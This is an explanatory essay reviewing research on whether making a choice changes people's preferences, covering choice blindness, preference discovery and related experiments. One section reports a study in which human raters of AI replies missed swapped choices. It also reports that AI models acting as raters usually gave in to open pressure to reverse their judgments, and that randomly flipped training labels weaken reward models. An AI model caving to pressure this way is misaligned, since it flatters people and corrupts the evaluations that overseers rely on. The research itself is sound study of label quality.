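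The error is easier to see when researchers measure a second choice instead of a rating. In 2007, Egan, Santos and Bloom gave four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys a choice between two of three stickers or sweets that they seemed to like equally. They then offered the rejected item against the third one. The children took the rejected item only 37% of the time, which the researchers compared with 50%. But if a child picks item A over item B, three orders of preference fit that choice: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of the three, so a child whose tastes never changed would take B only about a third of the time.

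### Taking both ratings before the choice

Chen and Risen measured the false spread by moving the choice to the end. One group of students ranked fifteen art prints, chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th, and ranked all fifteen again. The other group ranked the prints twice before making that choice. The choice could not have changed their rankings, because they hadn't made it yet and didn't know it was coming, but the researchers could still see from it which print each person favoured. Any extra spread in the first group would therefore be the effect of choosing.

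In the first study, with 80 students, the spread was 2.20 ranks for those who chose after the first ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after the second. The difference could easily have arisen by chance.

The results from the 40 students who chose last show where the false spread comes from. On average, the gap between their two prints narrowed by about a tenth of a rank. But before choosing, the 29 who later picked their 7th-ranked print had moved it an average of 1.14 ranks further ahead of the other, and the 11 who later picked their 9th-ranked print had moved it up an average of 3.36 ranks relative to the 7th. These movements nearly cancel in the average change in the gap because they go in opposite directions. The false spread of 1.75 ranks comes from counting movement towards whichever print each student later chose as positive, then averaging across all 40.

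Students in this study made twelve choices and took home only one poster, so perhaps they had little to justify. In a second study, 100 students chose between prints knowing that they would get the one they picked. The spread was 1.94 ranks for students who had already chosen and 0.94 for those who had not yet chosen. If choosing had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 6% of the time. About half of the spread that earlier researchers would have attributed to choosing was also present in students who had not yet chosen.

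This affects some well-known findings, including a spread in people with amnesia who could not remember what they had chosen. Researchers concluded from it that the process does not need conscious memory, but students show a spread even before they have chosen anything.

### What the corrected experiments found

Researchers have since run many experiments with this control or others that address the same problem. They report results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between people (the standard deviation). Kenworthy and colleagues had pooled 18 uncorrected studies and got a d of 0.61. Izuma and Murayama later pooled the four corrected studies they could use and got 0.26. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and got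 0.40. They found no sign that leaving failures unpublished had inflated the result.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic objected that this kind of research relies on ratings of loosely described things, often with nothing at stake, and that some of it deceives participants. They ran a large online experiment with lotteries for real money, and the journal reviewed their plan before they collected any data.

One lottery paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants chose it over an otherwise identical lottery with a 27% chance of the top prize. Others rejected it in favour of one with a 37% chance. Both choices were obvious, so participants learned nothing from them about their own taste for risk. Both groups then chose between the original lottery and a new one that paid £3.70 with a probability of 38% and £1.70 otherwise. The original paid slightly more on average but was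 riskier, so neither was clearly better.

If merely choosing something makes people like it more, those who had chosen the original should have picked it more often the second time. Over eight such pairs, they picked it 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected it. The estimated effect on the chance of picking the original was 0.4 percentage points, give or take about 3. These figures cover the 586 people who got every obvious choice right, and including the others did not change the result.

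| Evidence | Size | d (95% interval) | Chance that a random chooser shifts more than a random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected studies, pooled by Kenworthy and colleagues | 18 studies | 0.61 (0.55 to 0.66) | 67% |
| Corrected studies, pooled by Izuma and Murayama | 4 studies | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.42) | 57% |
| Corrected studies, pooled by Enisman and colleagues | 43 studies, 2,191 people | 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) | 61% |
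| Paid lotteries, Alós-Ferrer and Granic | 586 people | about 0.03 | 51% |

The last column converts each d into a probability, assuming bell-shaped variation. A probability of 50% would mean no effect. The d for the lotteries is a rough conversion from the test statistic.

The two corrected pooled estimates may be consistent. Their intervals overlap, and four studies are too few to estimate an effect precisely. The lottery result is harder to reconcile with them, since Alós-Ferrer and Granic recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2.

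The most likely explanation is that the first choice in the lottery experiment was too easy. Nobody has to give up anything to take a 32% chance over a 27% chance of the same prize, so there is no discomfort to relieve and nothing to work out. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* fits this explanation. In its experiment, participants compared the items directly, and the results showed no change after choices between items they liked unequally, and possibly some weak evidence of change after choices between items they liked equally. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that they did not test choices with trade-offs, and that researchers still need a sound way to do so with money at stake.

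Other differences may also matter. A lottery's odds and prizes are printed on the screen, while a poster leaves more room to find new merits. The lottery experiment also measured later choices, which are less sensitive than ratings because a small rise in liking changes a choice only when the options are already close. In four of the eight pairs, 86% to 98% of people picked the original lottery anyway. In the four harder pairs, people who had chosen the original lottery before picked it 0 to 3 percentage points more often, which was not a significant difference.

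### How long the change lasts

A shift that lasts ten minutes would matter much less than one that lasts for years. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to imagine that they were about to graduate and look for work. The students rated job features such as salary, holidays, commute and a private office. They then chose between two offers, one with better pay and holidays and the other with a shorter commute and a private office. They rated the features when they chose and again a week later.

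When students chose between two job offers, they rated the features of the chosen job higher than they had before, and those of the other job lower. On a scale from −5 to +5, their ratings favoured the chosen job by 0.41 before they saw the offers, 0.95 when they decided and 0.10 a week later. In a second experiment, 82 students made two such choices. The shift disappeared within 10 to 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers, and persisted only among those who chose the job with the higher salary, the long commute and the cubicle.

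The authors conclude that people build up a preference to help them make the decision at hand, and that this preference does not bind them in later decisions. They also stress that the students already leaned towards the job they chose, so the process amplified their preferences rather than reversing them.

These studies were small and used imaginary jobs. With 28 students, a small shift could have lasted without being statistically significant. The cover story probably also helped the shifts fade, because students were told that both employers had moved out of state, which left them no decision to defend. Simon and colleagues expect changes to last longer when people keep revisiting a decision, such as someone who regrets a car every time she fills it up, or when the features are new to them, as they are for the boot buyer or a first-time parent buying a pushchair.

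The fading is also evidence that something had changed. The false spread that Chen and Risen identified comes from errors in the first ratings, so it would not fade, and a third set of ratings should be as far apart as the second. But a passing mood that affected both the choice and the ratings made alongside it could produce the same pattern.

In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) examined when the shift happens. In their study, 178 people rated 100 snacks from 1 to 100, chose between 50 pairs and rated the snacks again. Some also rated both snacks while they were choosing. In those ratings, the spread was 4.0 points for people who then clicked on a snack and 6.5 for people whose ratings counted as the choice. By the final ratings, it had fallen to about 2 points in both groups.

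Part of this fall comes from the design, because when the higher rating counts as the choice, the chosen snack is bound to look good at that moment. Another of their results is harder to explain by errors alone. If people's tastes were fixed and they made errors equally often in both sets of ratings, the first ratings should disagree with both other measures about as often as the final ratings do. Instead, the first ratings disagreed with both the choice and the final ratings in 9% of choices, while the final ratings disagreed with both the choice and the first ratings in 6%. That fits a modest number of real changes of mind, although people may also just have got better at rating snacks.

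A similar pattern appears in repeated choices within one session. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed data from 30 people who had each priced 60 snacks at up to $3 and then made 210 choices between pairs. People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. The researchers could predict choices better by raising a snack's value when a person chose it and lowering it when they rejected it. The best-fitting adjustment averaged $0.18 per choice.

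That figure does not prove that choosing changed what people wanted. If someone's original price for a snack was wrong, adjusting it to fit each choice she makes will improve the predictions even if her tastes never changed. The better evidence comes from pairs that people saw twice. They were less likely to repeat their choice when more trials came in between, which should not happen if values are fixed and errors are independent. One proposed explanation is that people carry a state of mind from one choice to the next. For example, the sight of French fries might make someone want salt, which then affects her next few choices.

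There is little evidence that choosing something changes people's preferences for years. A 2012 study by Sharot and colleagues measured people's preferences right after a choice and again three years later, but Izuma and Murayama doubt that it shows a lasting effect. Participants made the control choices three years after the others, when the noise in their answers may have differed. The study also reported a significant difference from the control only in the first session.

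### From one choice to a broader taste

A temporary shift could still have lasting effects if it leads to more choices of the same kind. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, built a model of how this might work. In their model, a person has an ideal point for each feature of a product, and she tends to choose whichever option is closest to it:

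distance = √(Σ w<sub>j</sub>(o<sub>j</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>)²)

Here o<sub>j</sub> is how much of feature j the option has, p<sub>j</sub> is her ideal amount, and w<sub>j</sub> is how much attention she pays to that feature. After each choice, the model adjusts her ideals and attention so that she is more likely to make the same choice again.

Suppose two beers both score 0.2 for taste on a scale from 0 to 1, but their labels score 0.8 and 0.2 for colour. A drinker whose ideal starts at 0.5 on both features is equally far from both beers. She picks one by chance, her ideal colour moves slightly towards it, and she becomes slightly more likely to pick the same one next time. When Hornsby and Love simulated 10,000 such choices, the drinker developed a strong preference for one type and paid more attention to colour, even though nothing about the beer had rewarded her for it.

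The model predicts that a choice also affects how much people like things they have never tried. In one experiment, participants designed a toy robot and then tended to prefer new patterns that appeared on its back. In another, participants chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. When the chosen candidate later revealed a view on a subject such as abortion, participants were more likely to agree with it, whether it was left-wing or right-wing. These results extend the effect well beyond snacks, but loyalty to a candidate may be a different process from liking a poster more because you chose it.

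Hornsby and Love also cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a purchase the more often they had already repeated it. On its own, this is weak evidence that buying creates liking, because shoppers who always loved a product would also have the longest runs of buying it.

### When someone else makes the choice

Many of the older studies compared people who chose an item with people who did not choose, some of whom received one of the items as a gift. Chen and Risen found that this comparison has the same flaw. Researchers left out about a quarter of the choosers, those who had picked the item they first rated lower. They could not leave out the matching people in the other group, who had never been asked to choose. The 2007 experiment with children has the same problem. Children who received their first item at random later took item B 53% of the time, while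 those who had rejected item B took it 37% of the time. Fixed tastes would produce roughly the same results, with half taking item B after a random gift and a third after a choice.

In *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, Silver and colleagues found a similar effect in babies too young to talk. Across seven experiments, 189 infants tended to avoid an option they had turned down, as adults do. The researchers concluded that neither a liking for novelty nor the infants' existing attitudes explained the pattern. Infants have made few decisions and have little sense of themselves as people with tastes, so the effect probably doesn't depend on elaborate self-justification. But the change follows the infant's own choice, and may not occur when an adult chooses for the infant.

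Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan made a more direct comparison in 2010. Participants rated holiday destinations, then chose between pairs that they believed were flashing on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen actually showed strings of nonsense letters, so the participants' tastes could not have guided their choices and the false spread could not arise. When they rated the destinations again, their ratings rose for the ones they thought they had chosen. In another condition, a computer openly made the choice at random, and the ratings did not change.

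The experiment therefore suggests that believing one has chosen something can be enough to make one like it more. Experiments in which researchers secretly swap people's choices suggest the same. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* (Nakamura and Kawabata, 2013) suggests that choosing something may also strengthen people's commitment to it. When a computer picked a destination at random, the experiment found only that people showed no detectable rise in liking for it. They did not like it less, and they kept whatever views about it they already had.

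The evidence is also weaker than the contrast between the two experiments suggests. Izuma and Murayama note that the effect was significant only on a one-tailed test, which tests for a change in one direction. The lottery experiment may have shown no effect because the first choices were easy, but that can't explain the effect in the holiday experiment, where nobody weighed up the destinations at all. Perhaps vague options such as the name of a holiday resort are easier to re-evaluate than printed odds, or perhaps one of the two results is wrong.

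Egan and colleagues tried a similar approach in 2010 with four-year-olds, who chose without seeing the objects, and with monkeys, who seemed to choose, although the experimenter actually decided. That solved the original problem but created new ones. The researchers tested the children's preferences with a second blind choice, which can't reveal a preference. They tested the monkeys with ten real choices in a row, any of which might have changed what the monkeys liked.

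The evidence on choices people make themselves is fairly broad. Lee and Holyoak list studies that found shifts during medical, legal and hiring decisions. The studies comparing people's own choices with choices made for them used holiday names, stickers and sweets. In each case the computer or the experimenter chose at random, so participants had no reason to think the pick reflected anything about them. A friend who knows their tastes, or an AI assistant with a record of years of their purchases, would give them such a reason, and they might come to like the pick because they trusted the advice.

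## People who do not notice their choice was swapped

In the holiday experiment, people came to like destinations they only thought they had chosen. A harder test is to let someone make a real choice and then hand her the option she turned down. If she already preferred the option she chose, she should object. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tried this with photographs of faces. Most people accepted the wrong face and explained why they had picked it. The researchers called this choice blindness.

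### The card trick

An experimenter held up two photographs of women and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. For three of the fifteen pairs, he had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. He laid the photographs down and slid the rejected face across the table while his sleeve covered the chosen one. The participant picked up the face she had rejected and gave her reasons for choosing it.

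The researchers tested 120 people and left out two who saw how the trick worked. The others noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. In an interview afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and let people pick out photographs that might have been swapped. Even counting uncertain answers, people caught no more than 26% of the swaps. They were no better at catching swaps between faces that looked quite different than between similar ones. People with unlimited time to choose caught somewhat more swaps than those with two or five seconds, but still missed most of them. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed a trick like this.

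These people had no reason to watch for swaps. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most of them would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

The reasons people gave for swapped faces were about as long as their reasons for faces they had chosen, and independent raters found them just as detailed, emotional and certain. Some people mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, so they must have made up the reason after the swap. Others praised a smile that the swapped face didn't have, so they were evidently still describing the face they had picked.

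This weakens one of the four tests of a settled preference, which is whether the person recognises it as her own. A participant could sincerely accept and defend the opposite of the preference she had expressed a few seconds earlier. A good explanation of a choice is therefore poor evidence that the person wanted the thing beforehand. But the people who described the missing smile clearly had a reason when they chose.

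### When a swap affects later choices

The group's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) lists versions of the experiment with abstract patterns, spoken decisions and objects that people judged by touch. It also reports that people given the same faces again came to prefer the one they had rejected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) studied this directly in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*. After a swap, people were more likely to switch to the face they had been led to think they chose when they chose again, and they rated that face higher the second time.

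This design avoids the false spread of the older experiments. The experimenter decides which choices to swap, so people's existing tastes should be the same on average for swapped and unswapped pairs. Analysing only the missed swaps can still bias the results, because people may be more likely to miss a swap when they hardly cared which face they got. The change in preference may also be brief. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier findings that people liked the swapped option more within seconds of the choice.

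Politics is a harder test, since many people have held their views for years. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) approached people in two Swedish cities during the 2010 election campaign. Each person marked a voting intention on a 100-millimetre line between the left and right coalitions, then rated 12 statements about policies such as petrol tax. For 113 people, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original.

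Participants each had to explain about four of the altered answers, and they corrected 22% of them. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions then moved an average of 16 millimetres towards that camp, compared with 2 millimetres for 47 people with unaltered answers.

Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of the first group were willing to consider changing sides. That figure is too high as a measure of change, because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after, and 6% who started undecided and then picked a side. Another 19% went from supporting a side to undecided, and 10% switched sides.

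The shift also doesn't show that these voters had no preference beforehand. A woman who sees what looks like her own handwriting favouring the right on ten of twelve issues doesn't know that this evidence about herself is false, so she can reasonably give it some weight. About half of those whose vote did not move said they were relying on their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

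The result also varies from place to place. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran a version in Argentina for *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were less confident in the altered answers even when they did not correct them. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the other candidate, "at least momentarily". In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg altered people's answers to moral questions, and participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes at the time.

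### Noticing without saying so

Someone may notice a swap but say nothing, because she thinks she pressed the wrong button or doesn't want to accuse the experimenter of cheating. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) looked for this kind of covert detection.

In the researchers' first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs on a screen, and the computer swapped 8 of their 30 choices. They mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers told them about the trick, they looked at a sheet of all the pairs and identified 84% of the swapped ones, including 83% of those they had not mentioned. Ten people had not mentioned any swaps, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, were larger after a swap whether or not they mentioned it.

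A second experiment with 23 people used black-and-white faces, as the 2005 study had. This time, people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. They also wrongly identified about 9% of the unswapped pairs as swapped, so some of the 29% were probably guesses.

Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't mention. I would not apply that figure to the original study, because it comes mostly from the colour photographs, which are easier to remember than strangers' faces. Grassi's participants also mentioned more than half of the swaps at the time, against 13% in 2005, so they were much more alert. But the experiments show that researchers can't treat silence as proof that someone failed to notice. Grassi and colleagues also suspect that people who later prefer the swapped option may have knowingly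 changed their minds, or forgotten which one they chose.

Forgetting alone does not seem to produce the effect, as *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) concludes. How much people care about the choice probably matters too. In both of their experiments, Grassi and colleagues found that people mentioned swaps more often when they had been confident in their choice. They also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps.

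That fits the idea that settled preferences are harder to swap, but noticing a swap only requires remembering what you picked. A man who tosses a coin to choose between red and blue socks will notice if he gets the wrong colour, although he had no preference. A woman who has always preferred one brand of tea might drink another without noticing if it came in her usual brand's tin.

### Swapping the choices of people who rate AI replies

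The people whose ratings train chatbots often compare texts they have never seen before and have no stake in. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a single-author preprint, Wu (2026) tried swapping people's choices in this kind of work. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and had each of them compare 20 pairs of AI replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic.

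After some of these choices, a new page showed participants one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for their reasons. Four times per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected. The reply had no A or B label, and participants could no longer see the two replies side by side.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 182 (91%) pass. Wu gives a margin of error of 86% to 94%, but this treats the 200 swaps as independent, and all 18 objections came from just 11 people. AI models sorted the reasons by which reply they matched, and Wu then had the results checked by hand:

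| What participants wrote | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An objection | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Reasons that fit the reply they had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Reasons that fit the swapped reply | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Vague praise | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant read two replies to the question "Why is Lucifer referred to as the 'morning star'?" and chose the one that traced the name to Venus "shining as a bright 'star' in the morning sky". The next page instead showed the other reply, which began "Lucifer, also known as the 'Morning Star', is a planet". The participant praised this reply for "specific and accurate information" and said that calling the planet the brightest object after the moon and the sun would "clarify any misconceptions".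 Wu writes that this justification "traces entirely to the swapped content".

But that kind of answer made up only about a fifth of the total. In a third of the cases, people gave reasons for the reply they had actually chosen. They may have written down the reason they had when they clicked, without rereading the page. Nine people who never objected described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end, which brings the share who showed some awareness to 40%. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant said the reply was not the one they had picked, so someone who only criticised it counted as unaware. Haste, politeness and the wish to finish a paid task could all have contributed to the 91%.

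### Why 91% is not an error rate

In ordinary training, nobody swaps the replies, and usually nobody asks raters for their reasons. Wu notes that professional rating platforms also often keep both replies on the screen throughout. The finding matters more for a company that checks its raters by asking them to explain earlier choices, because a sensible explanation would not confirm that the recorded choice was correct.

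Another of Wu's figures comes closer to measuring the quality of real labels. Participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random clicking. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the dataset's raters about 63% of the time.

To see how much error this could imply, assume that everyone shares one true ranking and that each person clicks the wrong reply with probability e. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

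agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 63% requires e to be about 25%, and agreement of 56.1% requires it to be about 33%. Wu estimates that the dataset already contains 10–15% noise, which under this model would produce agreement of 75–82%. Either the labels are much noisier than Wu assumes, or people's tastes differ. Showing the same people the same pairs again would help tell which, but Wu leaves that for future work.

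A company might try to avoid the problem by using AI models as raters. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The nine could still read their earlier answers in the conversation, so this doesn't show that they had firmer preferences than people do. When Wu had the models give a first answer with no reasons, four became significantly easier to mislead, and one of those, DeepSeek-R1, went from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still corrected almost every false statement. Open pressure was far more effective than the false statements, and when Wu said that the other reply was much better and asked the models to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

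### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how many wrong labels it takes to weaken a reward model. Using 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Wu switched the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of the pairs, then trained two reward models on the data, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Gemma with 2 billion. Wu measured the average gap between each model's scores for the preferred and rejected replies in 8,552 other pairs with unaltered labels. The gap halved when Wu had switched 16.3% of the training labels for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

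An engineer checking the models in the usual way would have seen little sign of this. The standard check is accuracy, or how often the model gives the preferred reply the higher score. The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain why it hardly moved. If a share p of raters prefer reply A, and someone flips a share s of the labels at random, the share of labels that favour A becomes

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

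As long as s is below a half, the reply that was ahead stays ahead, only by less. The table starts from a gap of 1, where 73% of raters prefer A, and sets the predicted gap beside the accuracy that DeBERTa actually lost:

| Labels flipped | Predicted gap | DeBERTa's loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.57 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.37 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

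By this calculation, a gap of 1 halves when about 23.5% of the labels are wrong, which is between Wu's two results. Gemma's gap shrank more slowly than the formula predicts. Wu points out that commercial reward models are usually much larger, with 7 to 70 billion parameters or more, and may tolerate more wrong labels.

Smaller gaps are harmful when the order of the replies also changes. If every gap shrinks by half, the order stays the same. A model trained on conflicting labels should also be less confident in its scores. After Wu flipped 10% of the labels, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. This rose to 20% of pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, and 44% with half flipped.

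Wu tested the effect on actual replies by generating 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts and picking the one each reward model scored highest. Wu then scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. With half of the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random, yet the model's own scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Both results are unsurprising, because labels flipped half the time carry no information, and the highest of 64 scores will usually beat the highest of 8 even if the scores are meaningless. But they mean that a company can't use a reward model's own rising scores to show that its chatbot is improving.

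The effect depended heavily on which labels Wu flipped. Flipping labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the close calls, nearly destroyed the signal in both models, and DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently. When Wu flipped the same number of labels on the clearest pairs, the signal mostly survived, and DeBERTa ranked 23% of the test pairs differently.

Wu's explanation, that close calls account for a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns, is partly right. In training, a pair changes the model in proportion to how far the model's prediction was from the label. If the model already scores the right reply 3 points higher, the pair gives it a push of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 when the scores are equal. But if someone flips the label on the clear pair, the push becomes 0.95 in the wrong direction, so flipped clear pairs should do the most damage. Perhaps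 they did little because the model can learn obvious differences from many other pairs, while fine distinctions depend on the close calls.

The result would be worrying if raters' real mistakes also fall mostly on close calls, which seems likely because those are the pairs where people have weak preferences or none. But raters would probably guess on those pairs and be right about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group.

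## Learning one's tastes by trying things

A rater who guesses between two similar replies may have no preference between them, or may have one she hasn't found yet because she has never had to rely on either kind of reply. Many economists explain inconsistent choices generally in the second way. They think people have wants before they choose, but must try things to find out what they are. If they are right, a shop learns little from a new hiker's contradictory answers about boots, and much more from her answers after a year of hiking.

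### The discovered preference hypothesis

The economist Charles Plott named this view the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In 1979, he and David Grether had tried to make preference reversals disappear. As Sugden (2024) summarises the hypothesis in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but her choices don't necessarily reveal them. Biases can affect what she picks when a task is unfamiliar. With enough practice and enough at stake, she arrives at "considered choices" that reflect her stable underlying preferences.

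Consistency after practice can't confirm this, because someone who makes up a preference and sticks to it will also look consistent. Plott's hypothesis has a stronger implication, that people with the same tastes should end up making the same choices wherever they started. The experiments with unpleasant tones count against that, because people with different starting numbers did not settle on the same price after hearing the tone repeatedly. A later attempt to repeat the result found a smaller effect.

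The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected to Plott's division of the work, in which consistent choices need no explanation and psychologists only have to account for the deviations. Kahneman compared this to studying accurate eyesight and optical illusions as separate subjects. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly in clear air. A researcher who took the accurate judgments for granted would miss this shared cause.

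### Preferences for things a person has never met

Simonson goes further than Plott. In a definition that Kivetz and colleagues quote, he says that inherent preferences exist in a person over a long period, "even before being tested". His own example is a pillow he liked immediately. Another is the Nintendo Wii, a games console whose remote control responds to the player's movements. Many people liked the remote at once, although nobody had used one like it before.

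Kivetz and colleagues think players already wanted lifelike games, and that this broad disposition became a preference for a motion-sensitive remote only when players encountered one.

They also argue, in Simonson's favour, that many of the standard demonstrations of constructed preference would not work on people who wanted nothing beforehand. Shoppers tend towards the middle option only if they already rank the options from worse to better on each feature. Losses can't weigh more heavily than gains unless people experience them as losses and gains. So the participants in these experiments must already have had at least some basic preferences, such as for more comfort over less.

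*Preference construction and preference stability* raises a problem for any theory that people discover their tastes by trying things. Context can affect how much people enjoy an experience, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. If a walker tries stiff boots on a sunny day with friends, part of her enjoyment comes from the weather and the company. Trying the boots gives her better evidence than looking at them in a shop, but she still has to work out how much of her enjoyment came from the boots.

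### Where experience removes inconsistency

*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) collects several findings that fit Plott's view. Repeating a choice often reduces people's errors and biases, including the gap between what they will pay for something and what they demand to give it up. The paper cites the economist John List's 2003 field evidence on market experience, as well as a 2004 study in which Noussair and colleagues found that people making repeated choices can converge on the true value of an item. In the 2004 study, however, the experimenters had set that value themselves, so it existed before people chose.

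Repeating a choice may not be enough for people to learn their tastes if they get no feedback. The Allais paradox is a set of choices between lotteries in which many people's answers violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Van de Kuilen and Wakker found in 2006 that repeated trials made these violations less common only when people got feedback.

Sugden, Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer tested Plott's hypothesis around 2000. They gave people repeated practice with real money, sometimes in a market, and violations of expected utility theory often persisted. Sugden has long criticized the idea that people have underlying rational preferences, but Plott's hypothesis should have passed these tests.

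One way to reconcile these findings is to suppose that experience corrects people's mistakes about what an option will bring. Someone who overestimates her chance of winning a lottery can learn from playing it. Hearing a noise again teaches someone how unpleasant it is, but not how much money would make up for it.

Kahneman thought that people sometimes recognise one of their conflicting answers as the better one. In emails to Sugden in 2015, he described an informal study with two questions about a trip to the theatre. One asked people whether they would buy another ticket after losing theirs, and the other whether they would buy a ticket after losing the same amount in cash. People who answered the ticket question first often said no, then changed to yes when they reached the cash question. Those who answered the cash question first said yes and kept to it. Kahneman inferred that people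 regarded their answer about cash as closer to what they really wanted.

He also described a case where this failed. People gave conflicting answers to the same problem depending on whether it was described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. Neither answer struck them as the true one, and they were "dumbfounded". Sugden doubts that people's judgments about their true selves are stable even in the easier cases, because those judgments may depend on the context. Kahneman's evidence is too informal to settle whether they do.

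### Hard choices and easy ones

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, think both camps are right some of the time. On their account, people construct preferences when a product is new to them, and those preferences become stable as people gain experience. They ran three studies to find out what kind of experience makes preferences stable.

In the first, 84 students dealt with annoying sounds, which the researchers picked because nobody would arrive with a taste for them. The sounds differed in loudness, length and how many points they earned, and the points counted towards pay. Each student spent the first 20 rounds in one of four ways:

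- reading descriptions of the sounds
- reading the descriptions and hearing the sounds
- making easy choices, such as six seconds at loudness 6 for 0.15 points or the identical sound for 0.13 points, then hearing the sound they chose
- making hard choices, such as the 0.15-point sound or a louder one for 0.40 points, then hearing the sound they chose

All of the students then made 45 choices, each between two of ten new sounds, and heard the sound they picked each time. At the end, they divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they liked each. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a student's choices contradicted these final ratings.

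Among students who had started by hearing the sounds, contradictions fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. Contradictions also fell significantly in the groups that had read descriptions or made easy choices, but not in the group that had made hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices stabilised preferences fastest. But the planned comparisons found no significant differences between groups in the total number of contradictions. With about 21 students in each group, the lack of a significant fall in the hard-choice group is weak evidence that its members had already settled their preferences.

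The result for confidence is clearer. Students who started with easy choices felt surer of their later preferences than those who started with hard ones, and the gap lasted while both groups made the same 45 difficult choices. Feeling sure of a preference is therefore poor evidence that it has settled. The students who started with easy choices may have mistaken the ease of that first task for knowledge of their own tastes.

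The second study tested whether a single choice helps. Half of 182 students chose between two products, such as microwaves or running shoes, and the other half only read about them. Everyone then estimated how important each feature was to the average student and marked a range of acceptable answers around their estimate. Those who had chosen gave narrower ranges. The reported probability of a difference at least this large, if choosing had no effect, was about 5.5%. That matches a one-tailed test, and the usual two-tailed test would give about 11%. Because the students were estimating what mattered to the average student, the narrower ranges are also weak evidence about their own tastes.

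In the third study, 39 students answered questions about their own preferences. Each chose 12 times among three microwave ovens drawn from a set of six, and then rated all six. Over the 12 choices, the students became faster and gave narrower ranges for how much each feature mattered. The share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second.

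The students improved, but from a very low starting point. Someone picking at random from three ovens would contradict her ratings about two-thirds of the time, so in the first half the students did slightly better than chance. Even in the second half, nearly half of their choices went against their ratings. The design may also exaggerate the improvement. The later choices came closer in time to the ratings, so preferences that kept drifting would show the same fall in contradictions.

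### Tastes that people never discover

Delaney and colleagues describe how one of them avoided celeriac for years because she expected to dislike it, then tried it and liked it. She could easily have never found out, and she is probably still missing out on other vegetables for the same reason.

Plott hypothesized that people discover their preferences after sufficient experience. But trying something new means giving up something they already know they like. *Preference discovery and experimentation* (Cooke, 2017) models this as a trade-off between enjoying something now and gaining information that improves later choices. Delaney and colleagues asked what people would leave untried.

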